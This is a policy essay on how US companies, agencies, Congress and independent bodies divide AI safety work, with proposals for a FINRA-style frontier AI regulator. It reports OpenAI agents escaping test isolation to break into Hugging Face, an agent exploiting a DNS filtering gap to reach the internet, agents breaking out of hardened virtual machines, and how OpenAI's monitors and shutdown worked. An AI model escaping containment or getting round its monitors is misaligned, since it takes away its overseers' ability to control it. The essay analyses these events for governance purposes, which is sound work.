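# How responsibility for AI safety should be divided among government, universities, companies and legislatures

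## What has to be divided, and who does what now

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction, or behavior their makers never intended. In the United States, four kinds of institution play a large part in it: the companies that build AI models, the government agencies that deal with those companies, the legislatures that write the law, and the universities that do much of the independent research. People disagree about which of them should be responsible, partly because "responsible" can mean writing the rules, having the power to stop a dangerous product, or paying when somebody gets hurt. A person can sensibly want a different institution for each.

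The companies come in two kinds. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A deployer is a business or public body that uses a model in a product or service, such as a bank that uses one to answer its phones.

### The jobs

At least seven jobs go under the name of AI safety.

- Setting standards: deciding which dangers count, how to measure them and how much risk is too much.
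- Safety research: finding out why models misbehave and how to prevent it.
- Testing: trying out a particular model for dangerous abilities or behavior. Pre-deployment testing happens before release or use.
- Checking the tests: looking at whether the tester did the work properly and whether the company acted on the results. In a third-party audit the checker is neither the developer nor the government.
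- Stopping a release: making a developer hold a model back, or withdraw one that is already on sale.
- Reporting incidents: telling the authorities when something has gone wrong.
- Compensating victims.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the US Commerce Department, distinguished incident reporting from information sharing in its workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. An incident report is a formal notice to a designated government body, so someone has to designate that body first.

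Some of these jobs conflict when one organization does them all. A company that sets the standard, runs the test and judges the result can be lenient with itself at every step, perhaps without noticing. But separating the jobs also has a drawback, because an outsider who takes over the testing will know the model less well than the people who built it.

### Preventing, answering and paying

Responsibility can mean a duty to prevent harm, a duty to answer for one's conduct, or a duty to pay. Suppose that a bank uses a developer's model to handle customer calls, and a caller tricks the model into emptying someone else's account. The developer could have prevented this by training the model to resist such tricks, and the bank could have prevented it by not giving the model the power to move money. The bank has to answer to a regulator that can demand an explanation and punish a bad one, but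 the developer may not have to answer to anyone unless a law requires it. The bank might also have to reimburse the customer immediately, whoever was at fault, and then try to recover the money from the developer.

So the three duties can fall on different parties, and sometimes they should. Under strict liability, a company must pay compensation for harm it causes even if it was careful. A government agency that approved a dangerous model would have to answer to Congress, but US law mostly shields agencies from damages over such judgment calls.

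*Safeguarding AI Is Up to Everyone*, a Scientific American editorial from the early days of ChatGPT, raises the same question. If someone uses OpenAI's image generator to make a libelous fake, is OpenAI responsible or the user? The editorial also argues that AI's uses are too varied for any single agency to oversee, since a chatbot, a drug-discovery tool and a self-driving car can do harm in different ways.

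### What each body can do that the others cannot

Frontier developers hold the models, the training data and the records of how customers use them. Only they can retrain a closed model or switch off its safeguards for a test, and they will usually be the first to learn of a problem. Outsiders see only what the developer chooses to show them, unless the law requires more or the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download.

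If the law gives it the power, a government agency can demand documents, send inspectors, impose fines or block a sale, none of which a rival company or a professor can do. Agencies can also draw on secret intelligence about who is trying to misuse AI.

Only a legislature can create a new regulator, pass a law that binds a whole industry, and approve the money to enforce it.

Here, "government" means the executive branch (the president and the agencies), separate from the legislature. The distinction matters because a president can direct agencies only within powers that the Constitution or a statute provides, and the next president can reverse the direction. President Biden signed a broad order on safe AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Repealing a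 statute would have required a vote of Congress. A president also depends on Congress for new money. Trump's own AI order of June 2026 told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but the order relies on existing funds, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for that purpose for the next fiscal year.

University researchers have no product to sell, so they can study a model or a regulator and publish unwelcome findings. But they cannot compel anyone to do anything, they rarely have the computing power to train a frontier model, and some depend on the companies they study for access or funding.

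Courts and nonprofit evaluators also have roles. Courts decide who pays damages, what a law means and whether it stands, but only once somebody sues. The Justice Department, for instance, has joined a suit by the developer xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Nonprofit evaluators such as METR test models much as a company's own staff would, but have no product of their own at stake. Like academics, they depend on being given access to the models.

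### The division of labor in December 2026

Developers do most of the testing themselves. A frontier developer typically publishes its own safety framework, which describes the dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It then runs the tests, reads the results and decides whether to release the model.

Six companies have promised to add some checks to this. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed. If carried out, these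 measures would cover much of the testing and checking, but the accord created no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

The federal government's main civilian AI tester is a unit of NIST that began as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with an order from Trump that agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its powers did not change. On its web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the agency describes its work as voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards, and unclassified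 tests for demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It is also tasked with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which seems somewhat at odds with testing that technology for danger.

CAISI tests closed American models by agreement. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The new agreements allow tests before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Access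 to those versions is valuable because a test of the public version may measure only how well the model refuses, and someone may later find a way around the refusals. Still, a developer can decline to sign, and CAISI cannot block a model's release. CAISI needs no such agreement to test some foreign models. It could assess GLM-5.2, for example, because the Chinese company Z.ai published the model's weights in June 2026.

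Even the work of making a single test can be split between government and a company. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject, and that Scale built the test with CAISI and ran it on about 30 frontier models. The models got roughly half the questions right, and when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous, they still answered it in most cases. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that judging the results and making policy had to remain the government's job.

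Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a separate arrangement. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, decides with the help of a classified benchmark whether a model's hacking abilities are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask for that decision while the model is still under development. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

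The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, which may happen well before the public gets the model. The threshold covers only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen would not qualify. CAISI might still test such a model under its own agreements, but it does not run the process in the order. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency lead that process and only consult NIST.

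All of this is voluntary. Under section 3(c), the order cannot be used as authority for a mandatory license or clearance, and under section 5(c), it creates no right that a person could enforce against the government in court. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers don't take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, complained that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review" (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*).

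Outsiders can't easily judge the review because the administration has kept its terms secret. Semafor reported that officials finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline and briefed companies on it a few days later. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote, "We can't have secret, voluntary rules" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents anyway, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

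Besides using voluntary methods, the government used export controls in June to take two Anthropic models off the market temporarily. It therefore has some power to stop a release, though that power comes from trade law rather than an AI safety statute.

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general AI safety law, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, presented a discussion draft in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that shows what a federal law might look like. It would require large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, with penalties for those that did not. Independent organizations would audit them. The September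 accord also provides for outside audits, but not for penalties. The draft would also temporarily preempt, or override, some state laws.

Compensation falls mostly to the courts, which apply ordinary state law on negligence and defective products to harms it was not developed to address.

### Five answers

The leading developers no longer defend purely private testing. By the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each recently published a proposal calling for outside scrutiny of frontier models before public release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. They disagreed on whether the government alone should have the final say.

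The wider debate has five main positions. They concern partly different jobs, so it is possible to hold more than one.

- Companies should lead, with as little new law as possible, because they know the technology best.
- An industry body should write the rules, which would bind its members by law under the eye of a government agency; such a body is a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO).
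- A government regulator should have the final word, including the power to block a dangerous model.
- Legislatures should set minimum protections for the public that hold whatever a company promises or a contract provides.
- Universities and independent researchers should do the checking, because they have the least to gain from a flattering result.

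## Companies should lead, with as little new law as possible

People who want to leave safety mainly to developers usually argue that developers have inside knowledge of their models and can work quickly. A developer's staff can change a model and test it again the same day.

A federal agency that wants a new rule normally has to propose it, take public comments and then defend it in court. OpenAI went through none of these steps when it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28, 2026, because its own researchers had raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorized behavior. It is hard to see how a legislature could have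 written a rule about this in advance, since only someone working closely with the model would think to look for too much persistence.

Developers already have reasons to be careful. A bank whose chatbot gives away customers' money will look for another supplier and may sue. Fraud and negligence are already unlawful, with or without AI, so on this view a new AI statute would mostly add paperwork.

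Reporting requirements may also go out of date. Biden's 2023 order required reports on models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers have since made large gains by letting a model reason for longer when it answers, which doesn't count toward that total. In 2023, Hemphill and Longstreet argued in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk* that governments should let industries define their own best practices, partly because an industry can revise a code much faster than a government can revise a regulation. They admitted that such codes lack effective enforcement, so a lot depends on whether companies have an incentive to follow them. They were also writing about less powerful systems, and described AI far beyond human ability as decades away, if it ever came.

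Competition with China is another argument for keeping new law to a minimum. American rules mostly bind companies that do business in America. If Congress slows those companies and nobody slows their Chinese rivals, the world may end up with just as many dangerous models and the United States with less influence over them. This argument probably carries the most political weight, though competition at home can also tempt a company to cut corners.

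### Who holds this view in 2026

President Trump is the most powerful supporter of this view. In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Later that month he said the country would not be "putting on brakes" while it was leading China, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

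On September 29, the day of the accord, Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" by the companies. He added that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI", according to Kinnard (2026), in *'We can't stifle it'*. The second remark implies that existing law already gives prosecutors and investigators the powers they need, so Congress need not create new ones.

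The administration has been less consistent than this suggests. The physicist Steven Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, points out that Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of his June order, and that senior economic advisers argued that developers should release frontier models only after demonstrating their safety. Also in June, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models rather than leaving the industry to police itself.

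Some of the administration's allies suspect the motives of companies that ask for rules. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was pursuing a strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering, meaning that it was scaring lawmakers into rules that would hurt start-ups. When chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, some critics thought they were courting investors before their companies' stock market listings, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). These suspicions may be fair, but if the companies would exaggerate a danger for money, they might also play one down for money, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on their judgment.

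Among executives, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta come closest to this position. Kinnard reported that both have played down fears of runaway AI and stressed that each company is responsible for the safety of its own products.

Many investors and founders agree. At San Francisco's Tech Week in October, ABC News found them delighted with the White House's approach. At one event in a series organized by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, founders and funders said the approach would raise profits for companies building AI for defense and security. They may well be right, but their argument doesn't address safety.

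The most safety-minded developers only partly share this view. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to "enact safety and security requirements" and to make developers, deployers and users secure the systems they control. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a starting point for safety standards shared by companies. So at least one of the companies whose knowledge the argument relies on wants more law than the U.S. president does.

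### Gavoor's argument from weak agencies

Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, reaches a similar conclusion in *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026), but he argues more from the weaknesses of the alternatives than from the merits of companies.

Congress is slow and divided, he argues, so any regulation in the near future would fall largely to agencies working under existing statutes. But the Supreme Court has made their work harder, mainly through three decisions in 2024:

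- *Loper Bright* ended the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A company can now argue about what the statute means on roughly equal terms with the agency.
- *Corner Post* started the clock for challenging a rule when the rule first injures the challenger, rather than when the agency issues it. A start-up can therefore attack a regulation older than itself.
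- *Jarkesy* gave defendants a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seeks civil penalties for fraud. The agency had previously been able to bring such cases before its own judges.

An agency that stretched an old consumer protection statute to cover frontier models could run into all of these. Federal policy swings from one president to the next, and the states are producing a patchwork of mandates. Companies can't rely on any of them to predict what they will have to do in three years. Gavoor concludes that industry self-regulation will become a primary way of governing American AI in the near term.

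This seems plausible as a forecast but is weaker as an argument against legislation, because the decisions mostly hurt agencies that rely on old or vague statutes. Congress could avoid much of the *Loper Bright* problem by spelling out an AI regulator's powers. The decisions also don't reduce the powers of state legislatures, three of which have already passed frontier AI laws.

Self-regulation can mean several things, and Gavoor maps a range of designs:

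- **Voluntary codes.** Companies publish promises, which outsiders generally cannot enforce. The September accord is close to this.
- **Standards bodies.** Companies agree on technical methods, such as how to measure a model's hacking ability.
- **Bodies with enforceable rulebooks.** They audit their members, and a company that breaks the rules can lose its membership, its certification or its access to a market.
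- **Codification.** Congress later writes the arrangement into law, possibly overriding state rules that are excessive or conflict with one another.

The federal government could strengthen such a body without a new regulator, by tying its own purchases of AI to the body's benchmarks.

Gavoor treats antitrust law as the main limit on what companies can do together. Rivals can probably agree on a testing method without legal trouble, but an agreement to delay their products may look like a cartel restricting supply. Yet a joint delay is what one would want most in an emergency. He recommends transparent procedures, due process for members and careful limits on the information they share.

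Gavoor, quoted in City Journal, says companies govern themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention", which helps explain why they might accept his plan. The magazine, which the free-market Manhattan Institute publishes, is enthusiastic about the idea and compares the plan to a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Roughly, a company benefits from joining if following the rules costs less than the value of the business it wins by being certified plus the expected cost of the regulation it avoids.

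The wish to avoid regulation gives a company reason to police itself only if the threat of regulation is believable. If the president promises never to limit AI development, a company has less reason to accept audits that might embarrass it. The White House may therefore be undermining the self-policing it calls for. Some threat remains, since state laws are harder for a president to remove and the next president may think differently. Even so, a supporter of Gavoor's plan should probably want Congress to look as if it might act.

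### Koonin on use and development

Koonin, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former science official at the Energy Department, thinks that much of the debate confuses regulating the *use* of AI with regulating the *development* of more capable models. He considers it feasible to regulate use in hiring, lending, medical diagnosis, policing or driverless cars, notes that this is already happening, and does not object to it. He sees three constraints on regulating development.

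The first is verification. Inspectors can police nuclear weapons because making them takes enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials, which satellites and monitors can detect. Biological weapons are harder to police, but companies that make DNA to order can at least screen for dangerous sequences. Koonin finds nothing equivalent for AI. He writes that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast. The methods are public, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.

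His example is a small model by 2026 standards, though. The largest training runs need enormous data centers, which are easy to find even if it's hard to tell what is running inside them. Verification is therefore probably harder for models a few steps behind the frontier than for frontier models.

The second constraint is self-interest. Koonin argues that countries keep agreements when doing so is easy and abandon them when it is not, citing climate treaties. AI brings military as well as economic power, so the temptation to cheat on an AI agreement would be stronger. Democracies would mostly comply, and in public, but nobody could check whether authoritarian states were complying. Condon reported that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. This would probably not surprise Koonin, because sharing information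 requires little sacrifice.

The third is that AI is useful. Giving up nuclear weapons meant giving up a means of mass destruction, whereas limiting AI would mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery and higher crop yields. Doctors, farmers and software developers would object, and Koonin doubts that any administration could resist them for long.

He also thinks AI models have too many uses and change too quickly for formal safety tests before release to work well. He doubts that governments can supervise AI companies as they do banks. A bank cannot operate without a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI company that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its model for anyone to download.

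The threat to move may be weaker than Koonin suggests. A developer that left would still want American customers and chips, and the export controls in June showed that Washington can cut off a model's market. The three constraints count mainly against attempts to control AI development worldwide. They don't show that the US cannot impose duties on companies inside its borders, and Koonin doesn't claim that they do. His own proposal goes well beyond a voluntary accord. He rejects prerelease approval, but he wants the law to make frontier developers keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and open them in confidence to a designated government body. That body could require fixes before a problem became a crisis.

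### What OpenAI did on its own

Some of the best evidence for company leadership comes from OpenAI's conduct in 2026, although not all of it helps the case.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then decided one by one which kinds of work could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

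OpenAI had also built a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which review the model's actions and recorded reasoning. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers. All this was expensive, but OpenAI did it within weeks, a period in which a government agency would have struggled to write the specification.

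On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training was doing a search task with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to reach a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case, its evidence-based argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

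Monitoring did catch this one within 15 minutes. But staff didn't stop the run by hand until two and a half hours later, according to the Beijing News reporter 罗 (2026, *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*). That seems much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had announced in August.

OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. According to Condon, the company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed. The pause ended on October 1.

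OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published three weeks later, explains how the company moved its frontier training offline and used its strongest models to attack the new defenses. The agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. An outside tester without a model of similar ability might have missed some of these weaknesses, which is perhaps the strongest point in the companies' favor.

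In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out controls for research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job now stops automatically. OpenAI can also halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The automatic stop is probably the more important change, because most of the delay in September came before anyone stopped the run, and a faster manual stop doesn't shorten the time people take to decide.

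OpenAI has the knowledge and speed that supporters of company leadership describe, and it was willing to spend money. But it also set the time limit, apparently missed it, designed the repair and decided when the repair was good enough for work to resume. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and calls full safety cases an aspiration. Such documents would be more useful if somebody outside the company could read them and refuse to let the run continue.

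### Harm first, law afterwards

Lawsuits and prosecutions usually come after someone has suffered harm, which may be too late if the harm is large or hard to reverse. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told ABC News that self-policing "is no substitute for hard law". A lawsuit can take years, and he noted that only weeks now separate one generation of models from the next.

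Another problem with Trump's appeal to the Justice Department and the FBI is that the main federal hacking statute is aimed at people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorization. OpenAI says nobody instructed its agents to target Hugging Face, so prosecutors might find it hard to show that any person intended the break-in. The statute may therefore not cover the company, though it would plainly cover a human hacker. A negligence suit doesn't require intent, but the victim has to bring it.

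Supporters of existing law reply that it also helps prevent accidents, because a company that expects to pay for one has a reason to avoid it. The company can also choose the cheapest effective method without waiting for a regulator's approval. Supporters can also point out that a release test would have come too late for the incidents of July and September, since both happened inside OpenAI before any release.

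Both replies have some merit. The first works best for ordinary accidents, where the victim can prove who caused the harm and the company can pay. It works less well for a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Once the damages exceed that amount, a bigger disaster costs shareholders nothing extra, so the threat of damages gives them no further reason to prevent it.

The point about timing is a good objection to relying on release tests, but it also suggests that someone outside the company should be able to see what happens during training. The confidential records Koonin proposes would allow this without giving the government a veto over releases. He warns that such requirements can become "compliance theater", with companies producing documents that do nothing for safety. Still, an official with access to OpenAI's incident records could have asked in September why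 a run that should have stopped within the hour continued for two and a half hours.

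## An industry body should write the rules under public supervision

A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) is meant to use the companies' knowledge without letting each company judge itself. The industry pays for a private body that writes rules, checks whether members follow them and punishes members that don't. A government agency approves the rules and can overrule the body. Members can't simply leave when they dislike a rule, which is the main difference from the voluntary codes on Gavoor's list.

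### Stockbrokers and power lines

Most people who propose a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI have in mind the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Suppose a broker trades excessively in a retired client's account to collect commissions. The broker's firm had to join FINRA to do business with the public, so it must follow FINRA's rules. FINRA's examiners can demand the account records, and if they find a violation, FINRA can fine the firm or expel it, which would force most firms to close. The firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

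FINRA writes rules, but the SEC has to approve the important ones. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" existing rules (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate, proposed an AI version in April 2026, before any of the big companies did.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does a similar job for the power grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Its standards were voluntary until Congress made them compulsory in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A voluntary AI body that is meant to become compulsory in time might likewise stay voluntary until a serious failure.

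### Three proposals in two months

In June, Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggested a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, citing FINRA, NERC, the American Medical Association and state bar associations as precedents. These bodies differ in whether membership is optional in practice, since a doctor can practice without joining the American Medical Association, but a brokerage can hardly operate outside FINRA.

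FARO would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*. A federal agency would supervise it, and its board would include independent members alongside industry. But in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2026), called the audits "independent, voluntary". FARO therefore seems closer to the doctors' model than the brokers', at least at first.

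Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further in a personal essay of July 14, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that developers at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing method had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass before it could be sold in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide whether the method works. And because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could share its model two days before release and still meet the commitment.

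The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test models for hacking and biological dangers, deception, and attempts to get around safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design them at first, but Hassabis wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests so that nobody can train a model to pass them. A model would count as "frontier" if it scored above a threshold on benchmarks that the body chose, whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Models below the threshold, including most from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

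Hassabis also suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if things became serious enough. Authorization from Congress for such coordination would ease the antitrust problem Gavoor raised.

The third proposal came from inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Wall Street firms and AI companies would both help set the standards. The banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, while the AI companies wanted predictability after the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June and OpenAI had to change its Sol model before release because of a government request. Anthropic and OpenAI thought those interventions excessive.

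Bloomberg's sources left open what the regulator would test, who would fund it and what part the SEC would play. The SEC's usual job is to protect investors, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public.

All three differ from the plan of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants a federal agency that can block releases from the first day (Axios, *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, 2026).

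### From a federal plan to a private one

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the new body running within months, ideally "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The administration circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organization, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

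The companies carried on without it. In mid-September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body modeled on FINRA (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). By September 28 the project was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

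The White House accord followed a day later. It encourages AI companies to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", which Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, regards as an important concession by Trump. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he predicted that the administration's new AI czar, Jay Clayton, would implicitly approve the companies' setting up an SRO. Clayton, who is also the director of national intelligence, oversaw FINRA when he chaired the SEC. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the free-market Cato Institute welcomed the accord as a path toward a self-regulation standard, but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

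Clayton's task force first met on October 16 and has 120 days to do its work. It has committees on incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and enforcement and accountability, according to *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布*, by the Wallstreetcn reporter 杨. Clayton would not promise a date for the recommendations but told CNBC that they would come out gradually.

By early December Congress had not created an AI SRO, and Hassabis's deadline looks likely to be missed. If the companies launch their authority, it will lack the features that make FINRA effective. Without a statute, no developer has to join, and no agency has to approve the rules or hear appeals.

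### Thomas's design

Thomas has written the most detailed account of what such a statute should contain.

Membership in the industry body would be compulsory for any organization that maintains a model trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, so a model with 500 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. This threshold matches the one in Biden's 2023 order and has the same weakness. Thomas accepts it as a temporary measure and wants a test of capabilities to replace it.

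Thomas would have the supervising agency, not the SRO, control the threshold, because existing members would gain from setting it to suit themselves, perhaps to burden a new rival or deny it a vote. Hassabis would let the standards body choose its own threshold, which seems like a mistake for this reason. But his benchmarks would catch a small model that was unusually good at hacking. Thomas would let the supervisor add members case by case, but mainly to catch companies that had organized themselves to avoid the rules.

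The board should have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. (FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.) No independent governor could have a significant business relationship with a member company. The developers would jointly elect the industry governors, so that no company had a seat of its own. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

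A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Thomas wants people whom the industry respects and whose temperament is closer to an activist investor's than an eminent professor's. But the majority rule also gives the industry a veto. On a board with seven industry governors and nine independents, four industry votes could keep out any candidate who seemed too strict, while the independents could block one who seemed too soft. Over ten years or so, this would probably produce a board of people to whom nobody strongly objects, which might be a problem if the job calls for stopping a popular product.

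It is easiest for an SRO to write only enough rules to satisfy the statute. Thomas would therefore let the supervisor demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. This combines two existing powers. The energy commission can demand a standard from NERC but can't impose consequences for a poor one, while the SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules directly. Companies would presumably rather write a rule themselves than have an agency impose one, so the threat should keep them working on the rules.

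Thomas would let the supervisor edit rules only on subjects listed in the statute, to stop a politically minded supervisor from writing all of them. The supervisor would also have to take public comments, give reasons for its changes and defend them in court if challenged.

Examiners, separate from the staff who design the tests, would audit a developer's work from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Models that a developer kept for its own use would also have to pass safety tests. This is a big advantage over Hassabis's 30-day review, which would probably have come too late for OpenAI's incidents in July and September.

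The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests or stricter monitoring, while the supervisor would impose large fines and suspend models already on sale. A company could contest a finding before the SRO's board, then the supervisor, then a federal court, though Thomas expects most disputes to end in a settlement.

Thomas argues that an industry body would enforce rules against its own members because some developer will always gain from a given rule that burdens its rivals more. This is plausible for rules that affect members unevenly, but less convincing for a rule that would slow them all equally, which is the kind an emergency might require. For that case, the design relies on the SRO's legal duty to enforce, and on the supervisor's power to act directly or to punish the SRO for failing to enforce.

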